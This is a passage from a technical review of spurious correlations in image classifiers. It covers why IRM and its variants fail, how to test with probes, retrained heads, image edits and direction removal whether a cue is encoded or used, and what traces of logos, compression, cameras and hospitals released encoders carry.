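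The sum can also be a better predictor than the core feature. A head that used only the sum would be wrong on 0.2% of training images, while one that used only a core feature with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 would be wrong on 2.3%. If both spurious means became negative in a new environment, the head that used the sum would usually predict the wrong bird.

Colored MNIST has two environments and one spurious feature, which is enough environments to meet the theorem's threshold, although its binary colours don't fit the theorem's assumptions. Photographs may contain far more spurious features than researchers have environments.

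For nonlinear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a network that uses only core features near the training environments and all features everywhere else. Its IRM penalty is almost zero. With 100 spurious features, one version of it differs from the ideal invariant classifier on fewer than four training images in a million. But in a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like an ERM network on almost every image. The proof shows that such a network exists, but not that training would find it. The researchers extended their results to several alternatives to IRM, including one that penalizes differences in loss between environments.

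### A cue that escapes the penalty

Adding environments doesn't help if the penalty can't detect the cue. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces Colored MNIST to two binary inputs, shape and colour, and assumes unlimited data. When shape and colour match the label as often as in the original dataset, IRMv1 with a very strong penalty finds the shape-only classifier. The paper then changes the percentages so that shape matches the label 90% of the time, while colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment.

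In the table, a score of 1 means complete confidence in the class that the shape indicates.

| Classifier | Score when shape and colour agree | Score when they disagree | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the exact constraint | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very strong penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

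The IRMv1 classifier depends on colour even more than the ERM one, yet its penalty is zero. When shape and colour agree, its score is 0.96, which is too high in both environments, since the ideal scores are 0.95 in the first and 0.93 in the second. When they disagree, its score is 0.29, which is too low, since the ideal scores are 0.38 and 0.50. The penalty measures only whether multiplying every score by the same number would lower the loss, so the two errors cancel. Adding any number of environments doesn't change the classifier, as long as colour matches the label more than 72% of the time in each.

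The damage in this example is limited to confidence. All three classifiers follow shape on every image, so each is 90% accurate in every environment. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on coloured digits with these percentages, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ERM. With the original percentages, IRMv1 did clearly better.

Sampling error is another problem. If colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in three environments, an infinitely strong penalty selects the shape classifier. But if the percentages for shape and colour shift by as little as half a point, as they would in a finite sample, the same penalty selects a classifier that outputs zero for every image. A weaker penalty allows such differences, but if it is too weak, the network goes back to using colour.

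### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose λ. They also point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by its accuracy in the test environment, but did not tune ERM this way. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tuned both methods by the same rules. The table shows both methods' test accuracy on Colored MNIST when colour matches the label only 10% of the time.

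| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Unused images from the training environments | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| A training environment left out of training | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Images from the test environment | 30.0% | 65.2% |

The first two rules favour networks that use colour, because colour is the better predictor in both training environments. Holding out one training environment also leaves IRM with only one, so it can't detect that colour's reliability varies. IRM can learn to rely on shape, but only with settings that score worse on the training environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until it includes a way to choose its settings.

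They compared nine methods on seven datasets, training 45,900 networks. With settings chosen on unused training images, ERM averaged 67.0% and IRM 66.0%. Most of the difference came from DomainNet, a large collection of photographs, paintings and drawings, where ERM scored 41.2% and IRM 35.7%. With settings chosen on the test environment, IRM averaged slightly higher than ERM, at 69.2% against 68.9%, but only because of Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM's average was about 1.8 points lower.

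These six datasets are a poor test of whether IRM removes a spurious cue. Their environments differ mainly in how the images look (some are photographs and others sketches, for example) and were not designed to vary how well a particular cue predicts the label. The results are better evidence that IRM is not a useful general replacement for ERM.

### Later variants

Some later work changes how training enforces the constraint. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports that IRMv1 had a training and test loss of 0.69 on Colored MNIST, the same as predicting 50% for every image. An augmented Lagrangian method, which adjusts the strength of the constraint during training, lowered the training loss to 0.62 but left the test loss at 0.69. The paper's alternative, MRI, matches the average output for each label across environments, whereas IRM matches the average label for each output.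 With the same training method, MRI reached a test loss of 0.64, compared with 1.44 for ERM and 0.58 for an ideal reference model. Arjovsky and colleagues had warned that matching outputs for each label can fail if the mix of digits differs between environments.

IB-IRM adds a preference for features that carry little information. Among invariant classifiers with an acceptable loss, it selects the one whose features have the lowest entropy. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) gives an example where this preference fails. The cue is ±1 in one training environment and ±0.5 in the other, and its sign always matches the label. The core feature takes six equally likely values, so its entropy is 2.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for the cue. IB-IRM can therefore keep only the cue, and it then misclassifies every image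 when the sign reverses in the test environment.

In this example, the sign predicts the label perfectly in both training environments, so comparing its reliability across them can't expose the cue. Deng and Jia's solution uses counterfactual supervision, which adds information about what the label would be if particular features were different. All these methods also need labels, which much pretraining doesn't use. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) extends the IRM approach to unlabelled data.

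### Features or head?

On Colored MNIST, the exact IRM constraint would remove colour from the features. If the features encoded colour alongside shape, the best head would use colour and weight it differently in each environment.

IRMv1 doesn't require the network to stop encoding the cue, because its penalty depends only on the network's final output. The penalty can be zero if the last layer gives colour a weight of zero, as the toy head b + 0·s did with the background, even if the previous layer still encodes colour.

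Arjovsky and colleagues checked for invariance by plotting how often the label was 1 at each output score. The curves for different environments were closer together for IRM than for ERM, but they didn't coincide. Like the accuracy figures, these plots describe the output, so they can't show whether hidden layers still encode colour, which would require probes to test directly.

A better head can raise accuracy without any change to the encoder. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, used ERM to fine-tune a pretrained ResNet-50 on the training environments of several of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's datasets. They then froze the encoder, trained a new linear head on images from every environment, including the test one, and scored it on separate images. The new head was about 10–15% more accurate than the best existing methods. It usually did about as well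 as a whole network trained on every environment, but was about 5% behind on a few test environments. The same kind of head did not reliably do well on the pretrained features before fine-tuning, so the large number of features alone doesn't explain the result.

They conclude that ERM may already learn good enough features, and that the main difficulty is finding a robust head without data from the test environment. Their method for this, DARE, first whitens the features in each training environment by rotating and rescaling them so that they have equal variance and no correlation. It then trains a head that must give every class the same probability at each environment's average feature vector. For a new environment, it uses the average of the training environments' whitening transformations.

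The researchers also trained other kinds of head on the same frozen features. The table gives accuracy averaged over the test environments.

| Dataset | ERM head | Reweighted ERM head | IRM head | DARE head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 66.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| PACS | 83.9% | 84.0% | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| VLCS | 77.9% | 78.1% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| DomainNet | 40.1% | 41.9% | 42.0% | 42.4% |

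On DomainNet, IRM was 5.5 points behind ERM when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used it to train whole networks, but 1.9 points ahead when it trained only the head. IRM's poor record may therefore be partly due to the difficulty of training a deep network with its penalty. However, a reweighted version of ERM did about as well as IRM on all four datasets, so the table is little evidence that the invariance constraint itself helps.

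Features that are good enough for a robust head may still encode a spurious cue, as those of the CelebA classifier trained with GroupDRO did. Good performance on these datasets also doesn't mean that ERM always learns the core feature. The vehicles in Dominoes are a counterexample.

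## How can one tell whether a cue is encoded and whether it is used?

Researchers can't tell from accuracy alone whether IRM's features still encode colour. They train probes on the features to find out what the features encode, and new heads to find out how later classifiers would treat a cue. To find out whether an existing classifier uses the cue, they have to change the image or the features and see whether its predictions change.

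### Training a probe for the cue

Because the type of bird predicts the background in Waterbirds, a linear probe for the background needs to be trained and tested on equal numbers of images from all four combinations of bird type and background. Guessing then scores 50%, and so does predicting the background from the type of bird. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the raw accuracy of their gender probe on CelebA partly reflects label imbalance and the correlation between gender and hair colour.

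High accuracy can also come from a probe that is flexible enough to memorise the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for language models. Their real task was to label each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could only memorise the labels. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

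| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large nonlinear one could have done so mostly by memorising words. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. With a linear probe, the second layer of the language model scored 0.6 points lower than the first, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher.

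Control tasks need some adaptation for images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes them as assigning random labels to inputs. If every photograph got its own random label, any probe would score at chance on new photographs. The labels must instead be assigned to something that recurs across training and test images, as words do in text. In Waterbirds, one could randomly label each species "land" or "water".

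### When a probe finds nothing

A linear probe can miss encoded information, as in the earlier example of an encoder that stores the product w·b. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, show how training can produce a similar result. Their small autoencoder compresses 16 numbers, most of them zero, into four and then reconstructs them. They trained it to stop reconstructing one of the 16, called B, and used AUROC to measure how well various scores still detected B. AUROC is the probability that a random input containing B gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

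The first experiment froze the encoder and changed only the output layer. The AUROC of B's output became 0.505, which is close to chance. Resetting B's bias, a single number in that layer, raised it to 0.815. Because the encoder was frozen, it had kept its information about B even when the output didn't show it.

In the second experiment, they unfroze the encoder and trained it only to reconstruct the other 15 numbers. The score of a linear probe for B fell from 0.867 to 0.508. B is independent of the other numbers, so its contribution to the four compressed numbers only interferes with reconstructing them, and training shrank that contribution. A nonlinear probe made of decision trees still detected B with an AUROC of 0.718, down from 0.931. The remaining trace was faint enough that adding a little noise to the compressed numbers reduced this score to 0.506.

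These experiments used synthetic inputs and tiny networks, so they don't measure how often image encoders encode cues that a linear probe misses. They do show that a cue can still be encoded when a linear probe performs at chance. Nonlinear probes help, but they make control tasks more important because flexible probes memorise more.

### Training new heads

To test whether the features encode the object, which probes for the cue don't measure, researchers train a new linear head on balanced groups, as in Deep Feature Reweighting. High worst-group accuracy means the head can identify the object from the features in every group, whether or not the features also encode the cue.

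A low score has several possible causes. The encoder may not have learned the core feature, or may store it in a form that a linear head can't use. The backgrounds may be unfamiliar, as they were for the network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on grey backgrounds. The head may also have too little data. Balancing the Waterbirds training set leaves only 4 × 56 = 224 images to fit 2,048 weights.

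High scores also need a control, such as the encoder trained only on digits in the Dominoes experiments. Small test groups make accuracy estimates noisy. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 90% on that group has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, and a difference of two or three points between encoders may be due to chance.

The biased-head test uses the same frozen features but trains the new head on the original biased data, as would happen if someone reused the encoder without knowing about the cue. When Deng and colleagues applied it to their GroupDRO classifier's encoder, worst-group accuracy was 40.7%, less than half that of the classifier's own head.

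A head trained on biased data may fail because it follows the cue or because the encoder doesn't capture the core feature. To find out which, researchers can train another head on balanced data, using the same encoder. If the balanced head succeeds and the biased one fails, the encoder captures the core feature, but training on biased data keeps the head from relying on it. Both heads should be trained on the same number of images with the same algorithm. Deng and colleagues trained the two heads with different algorithms as well as different data, so the gap between the heads' scores doesn't isolate the effect of the bias.

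An encoder can pass the biased-head test while still encoding the cue. In the four-group example, the maximum-margin head had a score of 0.6w + 0.3b, so its predictions followed the background. If the encoder stored the background at a tenth of its original scale, the head's weight on it would also fall to a tenth, making the score 0.006w + 0.3b. The head would then classify every group correctly, although a probe could still read the background perfectly. A head trained for longer, or with a weaker penalty on large weights, might use the background again.

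### Editing the image

The most direct way to test whether a classifier uses a cue is to change the cue and leave everything else alone. For one image x and an edited copy x′ without the cue, *Inference Dynamics* measures the effect as

Δ = z_c(x) − z_c(x′),

where z_c is the classifier's score for the class c that it predicted from the original image. If Δ is positive, the cue supported that prediction. The predicted class doesn't have to change. For the toy head b + 0.5s, removing the background from a waterbird on water lowers the score from 1.5 to 1.0, so Δ = 0.5, but the answer is still "waterbird".

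An edit usually changes more than the cue. Cutting out an object leaves rough edges, and the result looks unlike any training image. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) dealt with this in *Noise or Signal* by comparing two edits. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, and pasted each object onto a background from another image. The new background came from the same class as the object in one test set and from a random class in the other. Both sets have similar pasting artefacts, so the researchers define a classifier's background gap as its accuracy on the first set minus its accuracy on the second.

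The table gives their results for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on images from the nine broad classes.

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| **Background gap** | **6.0** | **14.3** |

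The ImageNet network loses 19.9 points when the new background doesn't match the object, but it loses 13.9 points even when the new background comes from the right class. Without the second edit as a control, the whole 19.9-point loss would appear to come from the mismatch. The two networks would also look almost equally dependent on backgrounds, although the second network's background gap is more than twice as large.

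Xiao and colleagues also checked that changing the training data in a known way would change the gap. A network trained on objects with random backgrounds had almost no gap, and its accuracy on backgrounds alone was about 15%, close to the 11% expected from guessing.

Individual cases can be much worse than the average gap. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network predict the background's class instead of the object's. The method used to fill the space left by a removed object also matters. To make the background-only images, the researchers covered the object with a strip of the image's own background, because a learned image-filling model might put an insect back on a flower and so restore the feature they were trying to remove.

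### Removing a direction from the features

Some cues are hard to edit in an image. Researchers can instead look for a direction in the features that represents the cue, remove it, and measure how the classifier's predictions change. If w is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the edited features are

z̃ = z − (z·w)w.

For a linear head with weights v, this lowers the score by (z·w)(v·w). The second factor is zero if the head ignores that direction.

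A common choice for w is the difference between the average features of images with and without the cue. This can be badly misleading when the cue is correlated with the class. Suppose the features are a single number, 0 for every image of one class and 1 for every image of the other, and don't depend on the cue at all. Suppose also that 90% of the images with the cue belong to class 1, but only 10% of those without it do. The averages are

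- with the cue: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9,
- without the cue: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.

They differ by 0.8, although the features encode only the class. Removing this "cue direction" would remove the class and reduce the classifier's accuracy to chance, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on the cue.

Deng and colleagues describe this problem and measure the difference within each class instead. Images with and without the cue both average 0 in class 0 and both average 1 in class 1. Both differences are therefore zero, which is correct because there is no cue direction to remove.

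The same correction also helps when the features encode the cue. If the features include a second number that is 1 with the cue and 0 without it, the overall difference between the averages is (0.8, 1) and the within-class difference is (0, 1). Removing the overall direction shrinks the gap between the classes from 1 to 0.16 and leaves images of the same class 0.62 apart depending on the cue. Removing the within-class direction removes the cue from the features and keeps the classes fully separated.

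Even within a class, a feature can encode a cue although its average is the same for images with and without the cue. If the feature is −1 for half the images with the cue, +1 for the other half, and 0 for all images without it, both averages are 0, but the feature's value still shows exactly which images have the cue.

Removing one direction may also leave other copies of the cue. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which the features store a variable y twice, as (y, y). If a probe reads only the first copy and a researcher removes that copy, the probe fails, but a new one can read the second. A classifier that uses the first copy will also fail after the edit, while one that uses the second will be unaffected, so neither outcome shows whether the classifier needs y.

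Jiang found that information can remain in a network that processes sequences of symbols after a probe's direction is removed. In a task about nested brackets, removing the direction reduced a network's accuracy by close to a third, but a newly trained probe did as well as before. A better procedure is to repeatedly train a probe and remove its direction until no linear probe beats guessing. The effect is then compared with that of removing the same number of random directions, since deleting many directions can do damage whatever they represent. In two pretrained models, the full procedure lowered accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 3%. For one of these models, removing a single direction had lowered it by only 0.02%.

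This procedure removes only information that linear probes can find. If a cue is correlated with the class, each probe should also be trained on balanced groups, because otherwise the procedure may remove information about the class along with the cue.

The effect of a change also depends on where in the network researchers make it. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a vector for each one, plus an extra vector that it uses to make its prediction. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained one to count simple shapes, then replaced some of its vectors for one image with those from another. In the final layers, probes could recover the count from the shapes' patch vectors with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those vectors had no effect on the prediction. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but replacing the vector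 of a shape present in both images could change the answer from one to two. The experiments used a single network and 20 pairs of images.

*Inference Dynamics* tested cues in Waterbirds and UrbanCars by replacing the features at the cue's location, one layer at a time, with those from an edited image without the cue. In early layers, this reproduced most of the effect of editing the image itself. For 86–93% of the cues tested, however, it no longer did so beyond a certain layer, typically around 60% of the way through the network. The cue's influence had usually begun to spread to other locations before then. A classifier may therefore still be using a cue even if changing the features at the cue's location in a late layer has no effect.

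### Finding cues nobody has named

All these tests need a candidate cue. A drop in accuracy at a new hospital may be strong evidence of a shortcut without showing what the shortcut looks like. *Representation Is Not Reliance* addresses this problem by searching a network for candidate visual concepts.

One approach is to have people inspect a network's features. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2022) showed people the images that most strongly activated a feature, with the activating region highlighted, and asked whether that region was part of the object or only accompanied it. Fingers, for instance, are a spurious feature for the class "band aid". People judged each feature from a few images, but their judgements also held for many others. Singla and Feizi then used the highlighted regions to test several popular ImageNet classifiers and found that the classifiers relied heavily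 on spurious features.

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) inspected combinations of features for each ImageNet class. To validate a suspected cue, they looked for photographs that contained the cue but not the object. If a classifier still predicts the object's class, the cue is enough to trigger the prediction. This test can confirm individual cues, but it doesn't show how many others the search missed.

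Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tried to automate the search in vision transformers. They trained a second network to reproduce part of the transformer's internal computation with only a few features active at a time, and they treat each feature as a concept. The weights of this second network indicate how strongly one concept influences another. For a given class, they looked for concepts that strongly influenced the class but rarely appeared in a broader collection of images of it. They report two examples, graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", and both match cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had found.

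To check that the weights reflect the transformer's behaviour, Chen and colleagues disabled the ten most influential concepts for each of 50 random ImageNet classes. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, whereas disabling random concepts raised it to 66%. DINO's accuracy fell less, from 76% to 62%. These results support the estimates of influence but don't show whether the method can tell spurious concepts from core ones. A genuine feature of an object could also have a strong influence but seldom appear. Two examples are too few to estimate how often this happens.

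On the Waterbirds dataset, disabling concepts tied to only one kind of background raised CLIP's accuracy on waterbirds on land from 48% to 71%, while disabling random concepts lowered it to 22%. The researchers used images sorted by background, so the experiment tested whether they could remove a known cue, not whether they could discover an unknown one.

Searches that test one concept at a time also flag concepts that are merely correlated with the outcome or with each other, as Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *ICON Decomposition*. This is the problem from the example with averages of 0.9 and 0.1, repeated across a long list of candidates. The method in bit-ml's *bee aware of spuriousness* is instead based on how fine-tuning shifts a classifier's weights towards particular concepts. It produces a list of suspicious concepts for each class, which researchers then have to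 test.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) provide direct evidence in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that explanations alone are not enough. They trained networks to rely on artefacts that they had added to the images, so they knew which artefacts the networks used. They tested three kinds of explanation: maps of important pixels, scores for human-defined concepts, and rankings of influential training images. None was effective when the user didn't know what artefact to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The maps of important pixels also sometimes indicated reliance on an artefact that a network didn't use.

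The study predates the concept-circuit method, so it doesn't test that method. But the method depends on someone recognising what a concept represents, and a slight blur is harder to recognise than a bird feeder. A discovered cue is therefore best treated as a candidate to test by editing images and comparing the results with a matched control.

| Test | What it needs | Positive result | Negative result |
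|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the cue, with groups balanced | Labels for class and cue; a control task if the probe is flexible | The features encode the cue. A classifier may still ignore it. | This probe can't recover the cue. A faint or nonlinear trace may remain. |
| Group-balanced head | Enough labelled images from every group | High worst-group accuracy: a linear head can recover the core feature. The cue may remain too. | Low worst-group accuracy: the core feature may be missing or hard to read, or the head may have too little data. |
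| Biased head | The original training data, labelled test groups and a balanced head for comparison | Worst-group accuracy is much lower than with the balanced head: the biased data steer new heads towards errors that the features don't force. | This way of training a head doesn't cause a large drop. Another might. |
| Image edit | A way to change only the cue, and a control edit with similar artefacts | Predictions change more than in the control: the classifier uses the cue. | The classifier shows no reliance on the cue in these images. |
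| Direction removal | A within-class direction, new probes after removal, and random directions for comparison | The classifier depends on the removed directions, which may also carry other information. | If new probes still find the cue, the test is inconclusive. If not, the classifier doesn't need the linearly readable part. |
| Search for unnamed cues | Access to the network, varied images and people to interpret the concepts | There is a candidate cue to test by editing images. | The search found no candidate, but the classifier may still rely on one. |

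## Which spurious cues do released image encoders carry?

Researchers trained most of the encoders in the previous sections for a particular experiment, with a cue they had chosen in advance. In practice, people often download an encoder already trained on a huge collection of images and train only a new head. These released encoders respond to cues that nobody added on purpose, including logos, image compression and the staining methods of particular hospitals.

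### Logos and people

Two photos of garbage trucks can get similar features because both show a truck or because both carry a logo. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, distinguished these cases with BiLRP, a method that divides the similarity of two images among pairs of regions, one from each image. The similarity is the dot product of the two feature vectors. BiLRP first works backwards through the network to divide each feature's value among the regions of its image. If region p contributes rₖ(p) to feature k of the first image, and region q contributes r′ₖ(q) to the same feature of the second, the pair's contribution to the similarity is

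Σₖ rₖ(p)·r′ₖ(q).

Suppose there is only one feature. In the first image its value is 4, with 3 from the logo and 1 from the truck. In the second it is 3, with 2 from the logo and 1 from the truck. The similarity is 4 × 3 = 12. The two logos account for 3 × 2 = 6 of this, the two trucks for 1 × 1 = 1, and the logo-truck pairs for the other 5.

Kauffmann and colleagues applied the method to two photos of garbage trucks. CLIP's similarity score for the pair came partly from a logo in the corner, while SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' scores came from the trucks. On photos of fish, all three encoders responded to the people in the picture instead of the fish, and CLIP responded especially to faces.

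The researchers then trained linear heads to distinguish 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. They retested the truck heads after adding a logo to every image, and retested the fish heads on images that contained people, with the classes rebalanced.

| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
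| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo lowered accuracy by 4.5 points for CLIP and by less than one point for the others, which matches the BiLRP result. The fish results match less well, since Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points but CLIP lost only 2.7, not much more than the 2.0 lost by the network trained on labels. Some of each drop may occur because fish are harder to identify in photos with people.

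Kauffmann and colleagues describe the fish features as suppressed. The features can't be missing, because even the worst head picked the right fish out of 16 about three-quarters of the time. BiLRP shows which regions dominate the dot product, and that depends on the scale of each feature, but a linear head can give more weight to a small feature.

Removing the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most strongly to text raised accuracy on trucks with an added logo to 85.0%. Accuracy on the original images stayed about the same.

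### Annotated X-rays

Text can also mislead a medical classifier. PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a classifier on its features to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from two collections. One, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), contained only negative images. The other, hosted on GitHub, had 342 positive and 193 negative images.

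The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It made no errors on the NIH images but diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the negative test images from the GitHub collection. BiLRP showed that pairs of positive images had similar features because of written annotations on the scans.

The 40% figure comes from only 25 images, so its standard error is about 10 points. The encoder may also not be the main cause. In the training set, 2,552 of the 2,720 negative images came from the NIH, so a head could do well by using any feature that differs between the two collections. The main results include no other encoder on this task, so they don't show how many of the errors result from PubMedCLIP's response to text.

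### Traces of cameras and compression

Some cues are almost invisible. Kauffmann and colleagues also tested PatchCore, which finds manufacturing defects by comparing a product's features with those of defect-free examples. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.85 when they switched to a resizing method that smooths edges. The smoother images were better quality but lacked fine detail that had influenced the features. When they blurred all the images slightly, the score was 0.97 with the old resizing method and 0.96 with the new one.

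A larger study, *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025), tested whether 47 frozen encoders retain information about how an image was processed. The researchers trained linear probes to identify the processing applied to ImageNet photos. With encoders trained on captions, the probes could exceed 80% accuracy at identifying the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing. Guessing would give 17% for compression, which had six levels, and 33% for the other two. Accuracy was also high for some encoders trained on labels, especially ConvNeXt models, and was generally lowest for self-supervised encoders.

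Identifying the camera is harder to test fairly, because photographers choose cameras and lenses to suit their subjects. Ramos and colleagues therefore covered the middle 95% of each photo, which removed nearly all evidence of the subject. Every caption-trained encoder still identified which of nine manufacturers made the camera with over 20% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Some caption-trained encoders exceeded 30%, but no self-supervised encoder did.

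These probes show that the features encode the traces. To find out whether the traces affect other tasks, the researchers classified each test image by the labels of its nearest neighbours among the training images. They did this under two artificial conditions:

- Training images of the test image's own class have the same compression as the test image, and all others have a different one.
- Training images of the test image's own class have a different compression, and all others have the same one as the test image.

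If compression affects which images are close together, it raises accuracy in the first condition and lowers it in the second. In a follow-up paper, *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) call the difference between the two accuracies the distraction score. Their encoding score is the accuracy of a linear probe for the trace.

Ramos and colleagues measured a similar distraction score for cameras. They photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one photo of each pair to search for the other. The score is the drop in success when the wrong answers come from the same type of camera as the query instead of the other type. One encoder was almost always right when they came from the other type, but was right less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type.

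Compression had much less effect when it differed between the training and test images but was the same for every class. Accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when all images were compressed identically. A standard robustness test degrades all the test images in the same way, so it could miss the larger effect of compression that differs between classes.

### Varying the correlation during training

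Ramos and colleagues could not establish why the encoders had learned these traces. One possible reason is that the traces help predict labels and captions. In LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, photos of football, for example, are taken at longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues measured such associations with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two properties are unrelated and 1 when they correspond perfectly. Cramér's V between JPEG settings and object classes was 0.047 for the usual 1,000-class version of ImageNet and 0.067 for a version with about 21,000 classes. Released encoders trained on the larger version had higher encoding and distraction scores, but their training also differed in other ways.

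A controlled experiment removed most of these differences. The researchers defined 22 JPEG settings and randomly assigned one to each ImageNet class. They recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise, so Cramér's V was roughly equal to p. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the dataset.

At p = 0, a probe for compression did little better than guessing. The encoding and distraction scores rose with p. With strong correlations, accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images that followed the same pairing of classes and settings. The network was using compression to recognise objects, much as a Waterbirds classifier uses the background. Two vision transformers gave similar results.

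Only the pairing changed with p, so this is the clearest evidence that a stronger correlation in the pretraining data makes an encoder more sensitive to a cue. The comparison with unaltered ImageNet is harder to interpret. The network trained on it encoded compression better than the one at p = 0, which Stojnić and colleagues attribute to ImageNet's natural correlations. But recompressing each image with a random setting is also a form of augmentation, which could by itself have lowered the p = 0 network's score.

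Networks trained with a stronger compression cue also became better at encoding resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, none of which was paired with classes. In a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, probes for compression were most accurate in the middle layers. When compression was strongly correlated with class, their accuracy kept rising through the later layers.

To test training on captions, the researchers took about 40 million LAION images with camera information and sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. They then selected three subsets of 6.4 million images in which the association between topic and camera settings was weaker than usual (V = 0.166), typical (0.255) or stronger than usual (0.396). They trained a ResNet-50 on each subset with CLIP's loss. The subset with the strongest association consistently gave the highest distraction scores, and the one with the weakest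 tended to give the lowest. The encoding scores showed no clear pattern.

This supports the ImageNet result, though the evidence is weaker. The subsets contain different images, chosen to vary the correlation, so they also differ somewhat in their mix of topics. The ImageNet experiment changed only the compression.

### Reducing the traces

Stojnić and colleagues tested two ways to make a ResNet-50 less sensitive to these traces. The first was to add blurring, colour changes and conversion to greyscale to the augmentations used in training. The second, which also works on an encoder that someone else has trained, adds one linear layer after the frozen encoder and trains it in alternation with a probe:

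1. The probe learns to identify the compression setting from the new layer's output.
2. The new layer learns to make the probe's predictions uninformative and to push apart images with the same setting, while keeping each feature vector close to the original.

They repeated the two steps ten times. Because the layer and the probe have opposing goals, this is called adversarial training.

| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | Encoding: compression | Encoding: manufacturer | Distraction: compression | Distraction: camera | ImageNet accuracy |
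|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3% | 23.8% | 2.7 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
| Extra augmentations | 30.7% | 21.4% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| Adversarial layer | 31.2% | 19.4% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 18.9% | 0.3 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

Both methods reduced distraction much more than they reduced encoding. Even with both applied, compression could be recovered from the features with 24.7% accuracy, against 16.7% for guessing, so the repaired features still contain the cue. The methods lowered this network's ImageNet accuracy by one or two points. The adversarial layer also reduced camera traces, although its training used only compression labels.

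It is unclear how much information the adversarial layer removes. A drop in probe accuracy means that the layer has either reduced some directions to zero or only shrunk them, in which case a later head could scale them up again.

The extra augmentations also raised accuracy on a test set of sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. Training on greyscale images may help with sketches directly, so this gain may not come from the network ignoring camera traces. When the researchers added the adversarial layer to released encoders, accuracy on sketches and other unusual images improved most for the encoders that had been most sensitive to the traces. Less sensitive encoders, such as DINOv2, sometimes lost accuracy.

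### Hospital signatures in tissue images

Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue to make cells visible, and each laboratory's stains, procedures and scanners leave a recognisable mark on the images. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested whether ten released pathology encoders store this mark, using 2,000 small images from five medical centres, covering cancers of the breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach.

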